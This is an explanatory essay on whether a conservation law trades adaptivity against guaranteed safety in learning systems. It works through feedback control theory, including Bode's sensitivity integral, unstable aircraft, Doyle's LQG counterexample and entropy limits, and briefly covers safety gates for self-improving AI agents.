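# Are There Conservation Laws Trading Adaptivity Against Guaranteed Safety in Learning Systems?

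## Feedback, adaptation and what would count as a conservation law

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies feedback, which means choosing actions based on the measured effects of earlier ones. Control theorists have proved that some improvements to a feedback system make it worse in other ways. Engineers have also built adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while they run. Some early ones failed badly, including the one aboard an X-15 rocket plane that broke up in 1967. Machine learning now produces systems that choose actions and sometimes change the rule they use to choose them. Do similar laws apply to these systems, so that the more a system can change itself, the weaker its safety guarantee must be? The strongest version of this idea is a conservation law like those in physics, under which adaptivity and safety would have a fixed total and more of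 one would always mean less of the other.

### A thermostat and a cruise control

A household furnace with a thermostat illustrates most of the concepts this question requires, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses it as the first example. The furnace and the house together are the plant, which is the thing being controlled. The thermostat contains a sensor, which measures the room temperature, and a controller, which is the rule that turns the measurement into an action. The controller opens the gas valve when the temperature falls a little below the setting and closes it when the temperature rises a little above. Heat leaking through the walls is a disturbance, an influence the controller does not choose. The design is based on a model, a description of how fast such a house warms and cools, which no real house matches exactly.

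The chapter's second example puts numbers on what feedback buys. In a simplified car, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph. A cruise control without feedback sets the throttle once for 65 mph and loses 5 mph on the hill. With feedback, the throttle angle is ten times the gap between wanted and measured speed, so the gain around the whole loop is 10 × 10 = 100, and the speed settles at

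y = (100/101) r − (5/101) w,

where r is the wanted speed and w the grade in percent. The hill now costs about 0.05 mph. The factor 1/101 is the loop's sensitivity to this steady disturbance. For disturbances that come and go, the factor varies with their frequency, and control theorists call the whole curve the sensitivity function.

There is also a standing error of about 0.6 mph on level road, but scaling the speed setting up by 101/100 removes it, so it is not a necessary consequence of doing better on hills. The limit on the gain is more serious, because too much gain can make the loop unstable. A public-address amplifier turned up too far squeals because sound from the speakers re-enters the microphone and grows on each pass. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to another textbook, explains stability as the property that bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Feedback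 can destabilise a plant that was stable without it, as well as stabilise one that was not.

### Performance, robustness and adaptivity

Performance is how well the loop does its job when the model is right, and robustness is how well it still does that job when the model is wrong. Suppose the car's engine is 10% weaker than the designer assumed. The car runs 6.5 mph slow without feedback, but loses a further 0.07 mph or so with it. The rule connecting speed to throttle stayed the same, so this is robustness without adaptation.

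Adaptivity is how much a system changes the rule it follows, in response to experience, after deployment. Some thermostats do this in a small way. Honeywell Home's support page *Does the T9/T10 thermostat have any learning capabilities?* gives the example of a house that takes 30 minutes to heat. The thermostat learns this and turns on the furnace at 5:30 so that the bedroom is warm at 6.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. One of the earliest recipes, the MIT rule of 1958, moves a controller parameter θ according to

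dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ,

where e is the gap between the plant's output and the desired output, and k sets the speed of adaptation. The parameter slides in whichever direction shrinks the squared error. Much the same downhill step trains neural networks. An adaptive controller therefore has two loops, an inner one that corrects the plant and an outer one that corrects the controller.

In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) compared designs on one simulated plant, a lightly damped oscillating system whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. The plant also has unmodelled dynamics, in this case a fast component that the designer's model leaves out.

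| Controller | What happened |
|---|---|
| Conventional fixed design | Good until the plant changed, then seriously degraded |
| Robust fixed design | Slightly slower from the start, still acceptable after the change |
| Conventional design plus standard adaptation | Recovered its original performance after a transient, but a high-frequency oscillation remained |
| Conventional design plus robustified adaptation | Oscillation gone, adaptation slightly slower |
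| Robust design plus standard adaptation | No lasting oscillation and a smaller initial peak; final performance no better than the robust design gave on the original plant |

Each design in the table gives something up relative to some other design, which is consistent with a conservation law. But the losses differ in kind (slower response, a transient, a ceiling on final performance), and nobody has put them on a common scale on which they might add up to a constant. Nor can a handful of runs on one plant rule out a better design. Landau and colleagues also conclude that engineers should do the robust design first because it generally makes the adaptation go better, which fits poorly with a simple opposition between robustness and adaptation.

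Adaptation in this tradition assumes that for every possible plant, some setting of the controller's parameters will work, so the outer loop only has to search for it. Landau and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It allows for unknown numbers inside a known structure, but not for unmodelled dynamics, which caused the leftover oscillation in the simulation.

Annaswamy and Fradkov recount Feldbaum's 1960 argument that a controller facing an unknown plant must use the same actions to learn about the plant by probing it and to keep it steady by treating it cautiously. Feldbaum called this dual control. The two jobs conflict, because too much probing spoils the control and too much caution leaves the controller little to learn from. The problem can be solved exactly only in very simple cases, so practical adaptive controllers approximate the solution.

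### Learned policies and agents

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. In machine learning it is often a neural network whose weights, the network's adjustable numbers, are set by training before use. A robot that practised for a billion steps in simulation and then runs with frozen weights is still a fixed controller as defined above.

The line is harder to draw with language-model agents. An agent passes the text a language model produces to tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and repeats this for many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) models the agent as a closed loop in which the language model is the part without feedback. The surrounding software, or harness, determines what the model reads next, so it supplies the memory, the error recovery and any adaptation. An agent with frozen weights can therefore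 be quite adaptive, for example by keeping a file of notes.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its weights, its context and memory, its tools or its architecture based on its own experience, to do better in future. The change has to persist and alter the policy, so following a one-off instruction does not qualify. The survey described full self-evolution without human intervention as still an aspiration.

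*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) provides a scale of adaptivity. Everything is fixed at level 1. Level 2 lets parameters and memory change during operation, and level 3 adds a choice among ready-made strategies and tools. An agent at level 4 can also change the workflow that connects its components, and at level 5 it can revise its goals as well. Eslami and Yu call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy, which is acting without outside help under a given policy. A driverless car with frozen software can be fully autonomous but have no agency. Many worries about autonomous systems therefore don't bear directly on a trade between adaptivity and safety.

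### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, not just a good record in tests. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) breaks the task into a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. A verifier then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. The corresponding parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which may give a bound on a probability instead of a yes or no.

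A guarantee for the thermostat might be that the sensor stays within two degrees of the setting as long as the outside temperature is above 0°F and the windows are shut. An open window does not refute this guarantee, because it applies only when the windows are shut. It also covers only the temperature at the sensor, so the study could be cold while a thermostat near the living-room fireplace stays within range. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a 100% guarantee only under specified assumptions, and the methods available then could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

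Learning changes S over time. Seshia and colleagues describe two ways to handle this, which are to prove the property for every version the learner might become or to verify again as it changes. Under the first approach, a more adaptive system has more versions for the proof to cover, and adding versions can never increase the number of properties they all share. This is a real but modest reason to expect adaptivity to weaken guarantees. It falls well short of a conservation law because the property that matters may still hold for every version, particularly if the designer permits only updates that preserve it.

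It can also be unclear which of two guarantees is weaker. One guarantee is weaker than another if it covers fewer cases or promises less about them, but many pairs cannot be ranked this way. For example, a proof for a fixed controller might cover every plant within 10% of the model, including those with fast unmodelled parts, while a proof for an adaptive controller might cover plants with wildly different parameters but no unmodelled parts. Each proof covers plants that the other does not, so calling the adaptive system's guarantee weaker requires specifying which cases count.

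### Four grades of claim

Claims of a trade-off between two properties vary widely in strength. The strongest is that some total is conserved, meaning that no design choice can change it, so a gain in one place forces an equal loss in another. Bode's integral, a theorem about the sensitivity function, is the model case. Stein (2003) called it a conservation law and wrote that it applies to "every controller, no matter how it was designed". A Lund University course page, *The Bode Sensitivity Integral*, uses the phrase "the conservation law of feedback". To show that adaptivity and safety obey such a law, someone would have to measure both in units that can be added and then prove that the sum is constant.

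Machine-learning researchers also use "conservation law" for something unrelated. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a function of a network's weights that stays constant during idealised training. For the tiny model f(x) = abx, training changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Its value depends on the starting weights, which the designer picks, and it doesn't describe a trade-off between desirable properties.

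A trade-off bound is a proved limit on how good two properties can be together. A design short of the limit can still improve on both. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves the bound closest to the present question. It applies to a safety gate, a test that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system, when safe and unsafe changes overlap statistically. If the gate's probabilities of accepting unsafe changes have a finite sum over an endless series of proposals, its probabilities of accepting safe changes must also have a finite sum.

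An impossibility result proves that certain properties cannot all hold under stated assumptions. Moser and Frolov (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that in full generality no automated gate can do all three of the following: always reach a decision, never accept a change that fails to improve the system, and never miss an available improvement.

The observed trade-off ranks lowest. It is a pattern in existing systems, with no proof that it must continue. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed language models that help to control physical systems and found that formal safety assurances often fell as capability rose. They favour a layout in which the language model adjusts goals every few seconds or minutes while a certified controller handles control at the millisecond scale. They justify this by what existing theory can prove, and explicitly decline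 to claim a fundamental limit.

Other classifications divide the results differently from this one. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) groups theorems by the mechanism behind them, with trade-offs as one class alongside others such as indistinguishability and intractability. This grouping helps explain why a theorem holds, but it is less useful for judging how much a claim asserts.

A claim drops a grade when someone presents a design that the higher grade rules out, as *SafeAdapt* (2026) does. Its method retrains a policy for a new task under a hard constraint that it stay safe on the old one. The original policy was perfectly safe on the old task and failed the new task completely. Retraining without the constraint left no run on the old task fully safe in Frozen Lake, a simple simulated environment. With the constraint, every old-task run stayed safe and the policy still learned a substantial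 part of the new task. Adaptation improved without reducing old-task safety, so the two are not shares of a fixed total. A trade-off bound is still possible, because the constraint may limit how well the policy can ever do on the new task.

Textbook trade-offs have been overturned this way before. Statisticians long taught that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model grows, because a model with too much freedom fits the noise in its training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) showed that the error can fall again as the model grows past the size at which it fits its training data exactly. The old curve was accurate over the range of sizes it described, but statisticians were wrong to treat it as necessary.

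A less obvious error is to treat a sufficient condition as a limit. Eslami and Yu note that standard theory guarantees stability when parameters adapt slowly enough or when switches between controllers are rare enough on average. A system that adapts faster than the condition allows loses that guarantee, but it may still be stable, and another proof may cover it.

### Questions to put to each result

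Four questions clear up most of the confusion about a proposed conservation law: what it trades against what, which systems it applies to, which assumption its proof depends on, and which cases it doesn't cover. In Moser and Frolov's theorem, the trade is between never accepting a bad change and never missing a good one. The theorem applies to every gate that is guaranteed to finish, whether the gate is a reward model, an automated reviewer or any other program. The proof depends on generality: the agents may be arbitrary programs, including ones that refer to the gate judging them, and "improvement" may be a score that no program can compute. If the evaluation has a fixed length and the number of proposals is finite, the trade-off disappears, because the gate can simulate every proposal to the end of the test. Its guarantee then covers only behaviour within the test, not harm that a change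 does one step later.

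## Theorems for fixed controllers: Bode's integral and missing stability margins

Hendrik Bode published the mathematics behind his integral in a 1945 book on designing feedback amplifiers, and later engineers applied it to control. The result concerns a loop whose controller never changes its rule, so it can't settle a question about adaptivity by itself. It is still useful as the model example of a conservation law, though it constrains a design surprisingly little until one adds a fact about hardware.

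### The integral

Suppose a sine wave of frequency ω travels once around the loop. The loop gain L(jω) is a complex number whose size gives the growth of the wave and whose angle gives the shift in its timing. The sensitivity function is

S(jω) = 1 / (1 + L(jω)).

For the cruise control on a steady hill, L was 100 and S was 1/101. Feedback suppresses a disturbance at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and magnifies it where |S| is above 1. The dangerous value is L = −1, at which a wave comes back with the size and timing needed to keep itself going. Since 1/|S| is the distance between L and −1, the peak of |S| measures safety as well as performance. A peak of 2 means that L comes within 0.5 of −1, so a modelling error of that size could make the loop unstable.

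An unstable pole p stands for a motion that grows like e^(pt) when nothing controls it. With p = 6 per second, an error doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Bode's integral in its modern form is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ),

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of the loop and Re(pₖ), the real part, is the rate of growth. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. On a plot of ln|S| against frequency, the area below the axis then equals the area above it. A controller that is itself unstable adds to the total, but no controller can reduce it.

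Stein complained that this quantity had no name and proposed "dirt", because it is "stuff we would rather not have around". He compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but never gets rid of any.

### Proof and conditions

The usual proof integrates ln S around a large half-circle in the complex plane. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give one that needs only ordinary calculus. Write the loop gain as a ratio of polynomials, L = N/D, so that S = D/(D + N). The n roots of D are the poles p of the loop before anyone closes it, and the n roots of D + N are the poles c of the closed loop. Each pair of roots contributes an integral of the form

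∫₀^∞ ½ ln[(ω² + a²)/(ω² + b²)] dω = (π/2)(|a| − |b|),

and adding them up gives

∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = (π/2)(Σ|Re p| − Σ|Re c|).

If N has a degree at least two lower than D, adding N does not change the two leading coefficients of D, which determine the sum of the roots. Feedback therefore moves the poles without changing their sum. When all the poles are stable with and without feedback, the two totals in the bracket are equal and the integral is zero. Each unstable p counts as +p in the first total but as −p in the unchanged sum. The difference is 2p, and multiplying it by π/2 gives the πp in Bode's formula.

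The proof requires the closed loop to be stable and linear, with a rule that stays constant. If the loop is nonlinear or its rule changes, it has no single function S to integrate. An adaptive controller that keeps changing its own parameters does not have a constant rule, and researchers have had to find other ways to derive limits on nonlinear and learned controllers.

The remaining condition is that the loop gain fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If it falls off only like K/s, the right-hand side drops by πK/2. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) gives the simplest case, L = K/(s + 1), for which S = (s + 1)/(s + 1 + K) has magnitude below 1 at every frequency. If a car were a first-order lag with nothing else in the loop, the cruise control could suppress every disturbance without magnifying any.

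Real loops seldom fall off so slowly. Chen, in *principles of feedback design*, points out that a motor usually takes a force as its input and produces a position or a velocity, so the machinery alone often makes the loop fall off fast enough. Sensors and actuators add further lags. Seron and colleagues prove that the full integral also holds with any pure time delay in the loop, however short, even if the rest of the loop falls off only like 1/s.

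### Why limited bandwidth forces a peak

Bode's integral fixes the total area under ln |S| but not how high |S| must rise. Suppose a designer wants to reduce disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second on a stable plant. This reduction creates an area of 10 × ln 10, or about 23, below zero. The designer could offset all of it by keeping |S| at 1.01 from 10 to about 2,300 radians per second, which would amplify disturbances by only 1%, too little to notice.

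Stein objects to this plan on practical grounds. To keep |S| at 1.01, the loop gain has to follow a near-circle around −1 very precisely over that whole range. Above some frequency, physical systems become too unpredictable for this because of unmodelled dynamics, digital sampling, power limits and other factors. Stein calls this frequency the available bandwidth. The hardware sets it, and the controller can't raise it.

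Seron and colleagues make the argument exact by bounding the area above a frequency W. If the loop gain there stays below δ(W/ω)^(1+k), with δ under one half, that area is at most 3δW/(2k). In the example, with W = 20, δ = 0.1 and k = 1, at most 3 of the 23 units fit above W. At least 20 must therefore lie between 10 and 20 radians per second, so |S| has to reach at least 7.4 somewhere in that band. Engineers call this the waterbed effect because pushing |S| down at some frequencies makes it rise at others.

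The effect appears in routine design work on stable plants. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared five tunings of the controller for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite.

| Bandwidth of the design, relative to nominal | Peak of the sensitivity function | Factor by which loop gain could rise before instability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 1.58 | 3.3 |
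| 100% | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| 125% | 2.43 | 1.9 |
| 150% | 3.29 | 1.6 |

The faster designs rejected slow disturbances better but magnified those just above the design bandwidth more. Ruth and colleagues conclude that a satellite may point most accurately when its design bandwidth is well below the highest that the usual safety margins allow, because much of its sensor noise falls in the magnified band.

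Some plants force a peak in |S| even with unlimited bandwidth. If a plant's first response to a command goes the wrong way, its equations contain a number q, called a right-half-plane zero, that indicates how quickly it recovers. For these plants, Seron and colleagues derive a second integral that gives less and less weight to higher frequencies, so slight amplification spread over very high frequencies offsets almost none of the suppression at lower ones. Holding |S| to one tenth up to the frequency q then forces a peak of at least 10. If the plant also has an unstable pole p, the peak is at least (q + p)/|q − p| even if the controller suppresses nothing, which is 3 when q is twice p.

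### A claim to avoid the trade-off

*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) presents a controller that looks like an exception. It targets disturbances that almost repeat, such as the ripple in a motor's torque, and uses time delays to compare each cycle with earlier ones. Its sensitivity function S dips at every harmonic of the repetition frequency. Widening the dips doesn't push |S| above 1 between them, which Muramatsu describes as using time delays to avoid the sensitivity trade-off. The integral is negative, equal to −πω_bω_cT/4, where T is the length of a cycle, ω_b is the cutoff frequency of a filter in the loop and ω_c increases with the width of the dips.

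The condition on high-frequency fall-off has changed, because the filter is first-order and the loop gain falls only like K/s, with K = ω_bω_cT/2. The correction for this slow fall-off, πK/2, exactly equals the missing area. Muramatsu notes that the result agrees with the right-hand side of the classical formula. The delays determine where the dips lie but don't change the total.

A negative total also doesn't rule out local peaks. Preventing them requires keeping the loop's phase shift within 90 degrees, so that L never has a negative real part and the magnitude of 1 + L never falls below 1. Muramatsu does this by setting the filter's cutoff far above the harmonics the controller suppresses, at 100 radians per second compared with 10 in the main example. When the cutoff was below the harmonics, the amplification returned.

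One more lag in the hardware, however fast, would make the loop gain fall off like 1/s² and return the total to zero. In the digital version, the total is negative because the controller is modeled as reacting to a measurement within the same sampling instant, and one sample of computing delay would return that total to zero too. The amplification might then be spread thinly enough to be harmless, but only if the hardware behaved predictably at frequencies far above the harmonics. Bode's law therefore still applies to Muramatsu's design, which uses a wide bandwidth well.

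### The cost of an unstable plant

With one unstable pole p and available bandwidth W, a lower limit on the peak takes two lines. Almost all of the area πp must fit between 0 and W, so the average of ln|S| over that band is πp/W. The highest value can't be below the average, which gives

peak of |S| ≥ exp(πp/W).

For p = 6 and W = 40 radians per second, the exponent is 0.47 and the limit is about 1.6. A controller can reach this limit only by making |S| equal to 1.6 across the whole band. Such a controller amplifies every disturbance in the band, and its only benefit is that it keeps the plant from diverging.

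These numbers are for the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that Stein (1989) used as the main example in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture he later printed. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed for aerodynamic efficiency, which made it violently unstable at subsonic speed. Stein also required good performance at low frequencies, with |S| rising in a straight line up to 3 radians per second and staying flat from there to 40. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the resulting formula as exp[(πp + Ω)/W], where Ω is the 3 radians per second. The result is 1.73, and Stein reports about 1.75.

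Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that signals in the loop could shift by an eighth of a cycle before the aircraft became unstable. A peak of 1.75 guarantees only 33 degrees, and the best version of Stein's idealised loop reached 35. Several teams looked for a better controller and argued heatedly about who was doing it wrong before they accepted that the hardware didn't allow one. The X-29 flew under a relaxed specification and completed 374 test flights without an incident.

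Given the model, the area is conserved and its value, πp, is certain, but the peak is subject only to a trade-off bound. The minimum peak of 1.75 depends on the bandwidth W, which is a judgement and appears in an exponent. Stein chose 40 radians per second mainly because he thought the fuselage began to bend at about that frequency and the flight computer sampled too slowly to go higher. Grauer found from NASA's records that the first bending modes started at about 70. With W = 70 the same formula gives 1.37, close to what the specification required. Grauer's detailed models of the aircraft, at a flight condition where p was about 5, have peaks of 2.7 with the main digital controller and 2.0 with its analogue backup. Both are well above the minimum for either value of W.

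The practical lesson still holds after the correction. Stein suggested keeping the available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole, which lowers the flat minimum to about 1.37. Grauer redid the calculation because of NASA's X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft that is also unstable in pitch. Its engineers also had trouble meeting the standard margins and worked out lower ones specific to its mission.

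Stein also warned that the controller of an unstable plant must not fail, since "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". Any stability proof for such a plant is also only local, because actuators have limits and a large enough disturbance will be more than full control effort can correct. Sweden's Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989 when its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Its engineers redesigned the control laws, lost a second aircraft in 1993 for similar reasons, and succeeded after another redesign.

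Even a slow instability can be dangerous. Stein estimated the unstable pole of the Chernobyl reactor during its 1986 accident at only 1.5 to 2 per second. The control rods were too slow and too weak to stop the rise in power, and the operators had disconnected the automatic shutdown circuits. A formula that depends only on p and W would have implied that this plant was fairly easy to control.

Stein's lecture describes how adaptation can interfere with a particular safety mechanism. Safety-critical aircraft run several copies of the controller and let the majority outvote a faulty one. If each copy also estimates the plant's parameters from its own noisy sensors, the estimates drift apart like random walks and eventually differ by more than any agreement threshold. The voting logic then can't distinguish a faulty copy from a healthy one with different estimates. Stein adds that any controller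 with free-running integrators or switching modes has the same problem. Designers can largely restore the voting mechanism by making the copies exchange data, but this requires additional communication hardware that is itself extremely reliable.

### Balancing a stick

An extendable pointer balanced upright on a palm behaves like the unstable aircraft, with p roughly √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the pointer's effective length. A shorter pointer therefore falls faster. Stein estimates that flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a stick one foot long.

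Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, add the delay τ between seeing the stick move and moving the hand. They work with the companion function T = 1 − S, which gives the factor by which errors in seeing the stick turn into movement of the stick. Any controller that stabilises the stick must have T = 1 at s = p. The delay puts a factor e^(−τs) into T, and that factor has shrunk to e^(−τp) at s = p, so the rest of T has to be as large as e^(τp) there to compensate. A theorem about complex functions then implies that T is at least that large at some ordinary frequency:

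peak of |T| ≥ e^(τp).

The table shows this calculation for a light stick and a 3.25 kg arm, the masses Leong and Doyle use. They consider 0.3 seconds a typical delay and 0.2 seconds probably too fast for a person.

| Delay | Smallest possible peak, l = 1 m | Smallest possible peak, l = 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 s | 4.9 | 24 |

Shortening the stick and slowing the reaction multiply each other's effect, because both appear in the same exponent. The stick's weight hardly matters. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is more tiring to hold.

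Looking below the stick's effective length introduces a right-half-plane zero, and the unavoidable amplification grows by the earlier factor (p + q)/|p − q|. That factor is about six when the gaze is fixed halfway up the stick. Leong and Doyle suggest testing this by wearing a cap that blocks the view of the tip, which makes the same stick much harder to balance.

Within this linear model, the limits hold whatever the brain computes, but a person can loosen them by looking at the tip, choosing a longer stick or reacting sooner. Leong and Doyle attribute part of the skill of trained balancers to a shorter delay. Bode-type laws fix a total for a given plant, sensor and delay, so a designer who can change any of those can change the total.

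### Doyle's counterexample

The missing stability margins are a different kind of result from Bode's integral, although people often cite the two together. By the 1970s many control theorists designed controllers by optimisation. They chose the controller that minimised a sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If the controller can measure every variable of the plant exactly, this method has a safety guarantee of 60 degrees of phase margin and tolerance for a twofold error in gain.

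Usually the controller has only a few noisy measurements. The optimal design then combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's variables from the measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimates. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," shows that adding the filter removes the safety guarantee.

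His proof is one small example:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w
y = x₁ + v

The controller measures only y, which includes sensor noise v, and sets the input u. The disturbance w has strength σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q leads to tighter control. The number m is the actuator's true strength, which the designer assumes is exactly 1.

The optimal feedback rule is u = −f × (the sum of the two estimates), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its prediction of y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). For the closed loop to be stable, every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial must be positive, and the last one is 1 + (1 − m)df. The loop therefore becomes unstable once

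m > 1 + 1/(df).

Both d and f always exceed 4, so an actuator 6.25% stronger than the designer assumed makes the system unstable whatever the values of q and σ. The tolerance for extra strength is at most 5.6% when q = σ = 1, 0.67% when both are 100, and 0.01% when both are 10,000. Doyle points out that engineers had been raising q and σ as an informal way to make their designs less sensitive.

The optimality proof is correct. When m is exactly 1, no controller has a lower average cost. But the cost contains no term for m being wrong, so the optimisation can remove all tolerance for that error to slightly reduce the errors that the cost does include.

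The plant itself does not impose this fragility. Consider a plainer controller that acts on the same measurement y and on its rate of change, through the transfer function −(100 + 20s)/(0.01s + 1). The characteristic polynomial becomes

0.01s³ + 0.98s² + (20m − 1.99)s + (1 + 100m),

which is stable for every m above about 0.11. The actuator could lose almost nine tenths of its strength, or gain any amount, without destabilising the loop.

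Bode's integral is 2π for both controllers, because the plant has two unstable poles at 1, both controllers are stable, and both loops fall off fast enough. The LQG design with q = σ = 1 concentrates much of its amplification at the lowest frequencies, where |S| reaches 1 + df, or about 19. The plainer controller has |S| = 1/101 there and spreads its amplification over high frequencies, where |S| never exceeds about 1.2. The LQG loop fails after a 5.6% error and the other tolerates almost any error, even though the integral is the same, so the missing margin can't be a consequence of the conservation law.

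The plainer controller does pass more sensor noise to the actuator, and it needs hardware that behaves predictably to 100 radians per second and beyond. There is a trade-off between noise and robustness, but Doyle's example doesn't establish a fixed rate of exchange. He suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, to gain robustness in exchange for a slightly worse estimate. He also wrote that arbitrarily small margins can occur on stable plants, and that designers who use LQG must test the margins of each design.

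## Theorems for any controller: how much uncertainty feedback can handle

Bode's integral applies to linear controllers whose rule stays constant. If the plant is linear, a version of the law holds for every controller that works from past and present measurements, including nonlinear controllers and neural networks that keep training while they run. For plants that are themselves uncertain, other theorems give thresholds of uncertainty beyond which no feedback works. Below some of those thresholds, adaptation makes control possible.

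### Bode's law without a sensitivity function

The general version uses differential entropy, which measures on a logarithmic scale how spread out a random quantity is. Halving the spread lowers the entropy by one bit. In *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, Martins and Dahleh (2008) derive what they call a conservation law for causal feedback, meaning feedback that can't use future measurements. Such feedback cannot reduce the entropy that outside disturbances put into a loop. It can only move that entropy to other times or frequencies.

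An earlier conference paper, Martins and Dahleh's *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (2005), contains a short proof for plants that move in discrete steps. At step k the controller issues a command u(k), a random disturbance w(k) adds to it, and the sum e(k) drives the plant. The controller must choose u(k) before it has any information about w(k). Adding a number chosen in advance shifts the distribution of w(k) without narrowing it, so e(k) is at least as unpredictable as w(k). Summing over the steps shows that the entropy rate of e (its entropy per step) is at least that of w. The proof holds even if the controller is nonlinear or changes its rule over time.

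Instability raises the minimum. If an initial error in the plant's state would grow by a factor λ at each step, the controller can contain it only if e carries at least log₂|λ| bits per step about that error. Since a Gaussian signal has the most entropy for a given variance, Martins and Dahleh can turn the result into a statement about power:

(1/2π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the integral runs from −π to π and the sum covers the unstable modes. S(ω) is now the square root of the ratio between the power of e and the power of the disturbance at frequency ω. For a linear controller it equals the size of the ordinary sensitivity function, and the two sides are then equal under the conditions of the discrete-time theorem that Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove. A nonlinear controller can make the left side larger but never smaller.

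The theorem assumes a linear plant with constant dynamics and a stationary Gaussian disturbance. The mean square of the plant's state must stay bounded, and the signals must settle into a steady statistical pattern. A controller that never stops learning may violate this last condition, and then S(ω) is undefined. Martins and Dahleh also prove a version that doesn't need the condition, which limits the covariances of e over a long time.

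*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that such limits cover learning-based controllers. Suppose a neural network controls a plant that doubles its errors at every step. The average of log₂ S must be at least 1, so whatever the network's size or training, it at least doubles the disturbance at some frequency. The X-29 has an unstable pole of 6 per second, so with a controller running 40 times a second, λ would be e^0.15 and the minimum peak only 1.16. Stein's 1.75 is higher because the entropy theorem leaves out his requirements on bandwidth and low-frequency performance.

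Better information loosens the limits by calculable amounts. If measurements reach the controller through a channel carrying C bits per step, the total suppression, averaged over all frequencies, can't exceed C − Σ log₂|λᵢ|. With λ = 2 and C = 3, that leaves two bits per step. The controller could then suppress disturbances at most sixteenfold over half the frequency band. If it did, the first inequality would force an average amplification of at least 64-fold over the other half. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) gave the controller advance notice of the disturbance through a limited channel, which changed Bode's limit only by a constant.

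Nonlinear plants have a similar law, but it is harder to use. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) expresses it as a difference between two entropy rates, which reduces to Bode's integral in the linear Gaussian case. A nonlinear plant may amplify errors at different rates in different states, so a designer generally has no fixed list of λs for calculating the minimum.

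### Uncertainty that never gets old

The entropy results concern disturbances added to a plant. Randomness in the plant's own parameters can be worse. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that an optimal control problem can have no infinite-horizon solution once the parameters are uncertain enough. The simplest case is

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + u(t),

where a(t) is a fresh, independent random number at each step, with mean m and variance σ². The controller knows m, σ² and the current state exactly, but has to choose u(t) before a(t) appears. Given x(t), the mean square of the next state is

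σ² x(t)² + (m x(t) + u(t))².

Choosing u(t) = −m x(t) removes the second term, but no choice of u(t) affects the first. The mean square therefore grows by a factor of at least σ² per step, so no controller can keep it bounded if σ² is above 1. At σ² = 1.21, it grows about 14,000-fold in 50 steps.

Learning doesn't help here because past values of a(t) carry no information about the next one. If a were random but constant, the controller could calculate it from the first transition and cancel it afterward, however large its variance.

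Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys a result that connects these two extremes. The parameter switches between two values, a₁ and a₂, with probability p at each step, and the controller can't observe which value is in force. Feedback can stabilise this plant exactly when

(a₁ − a₂)² p(1 − p) < 1.

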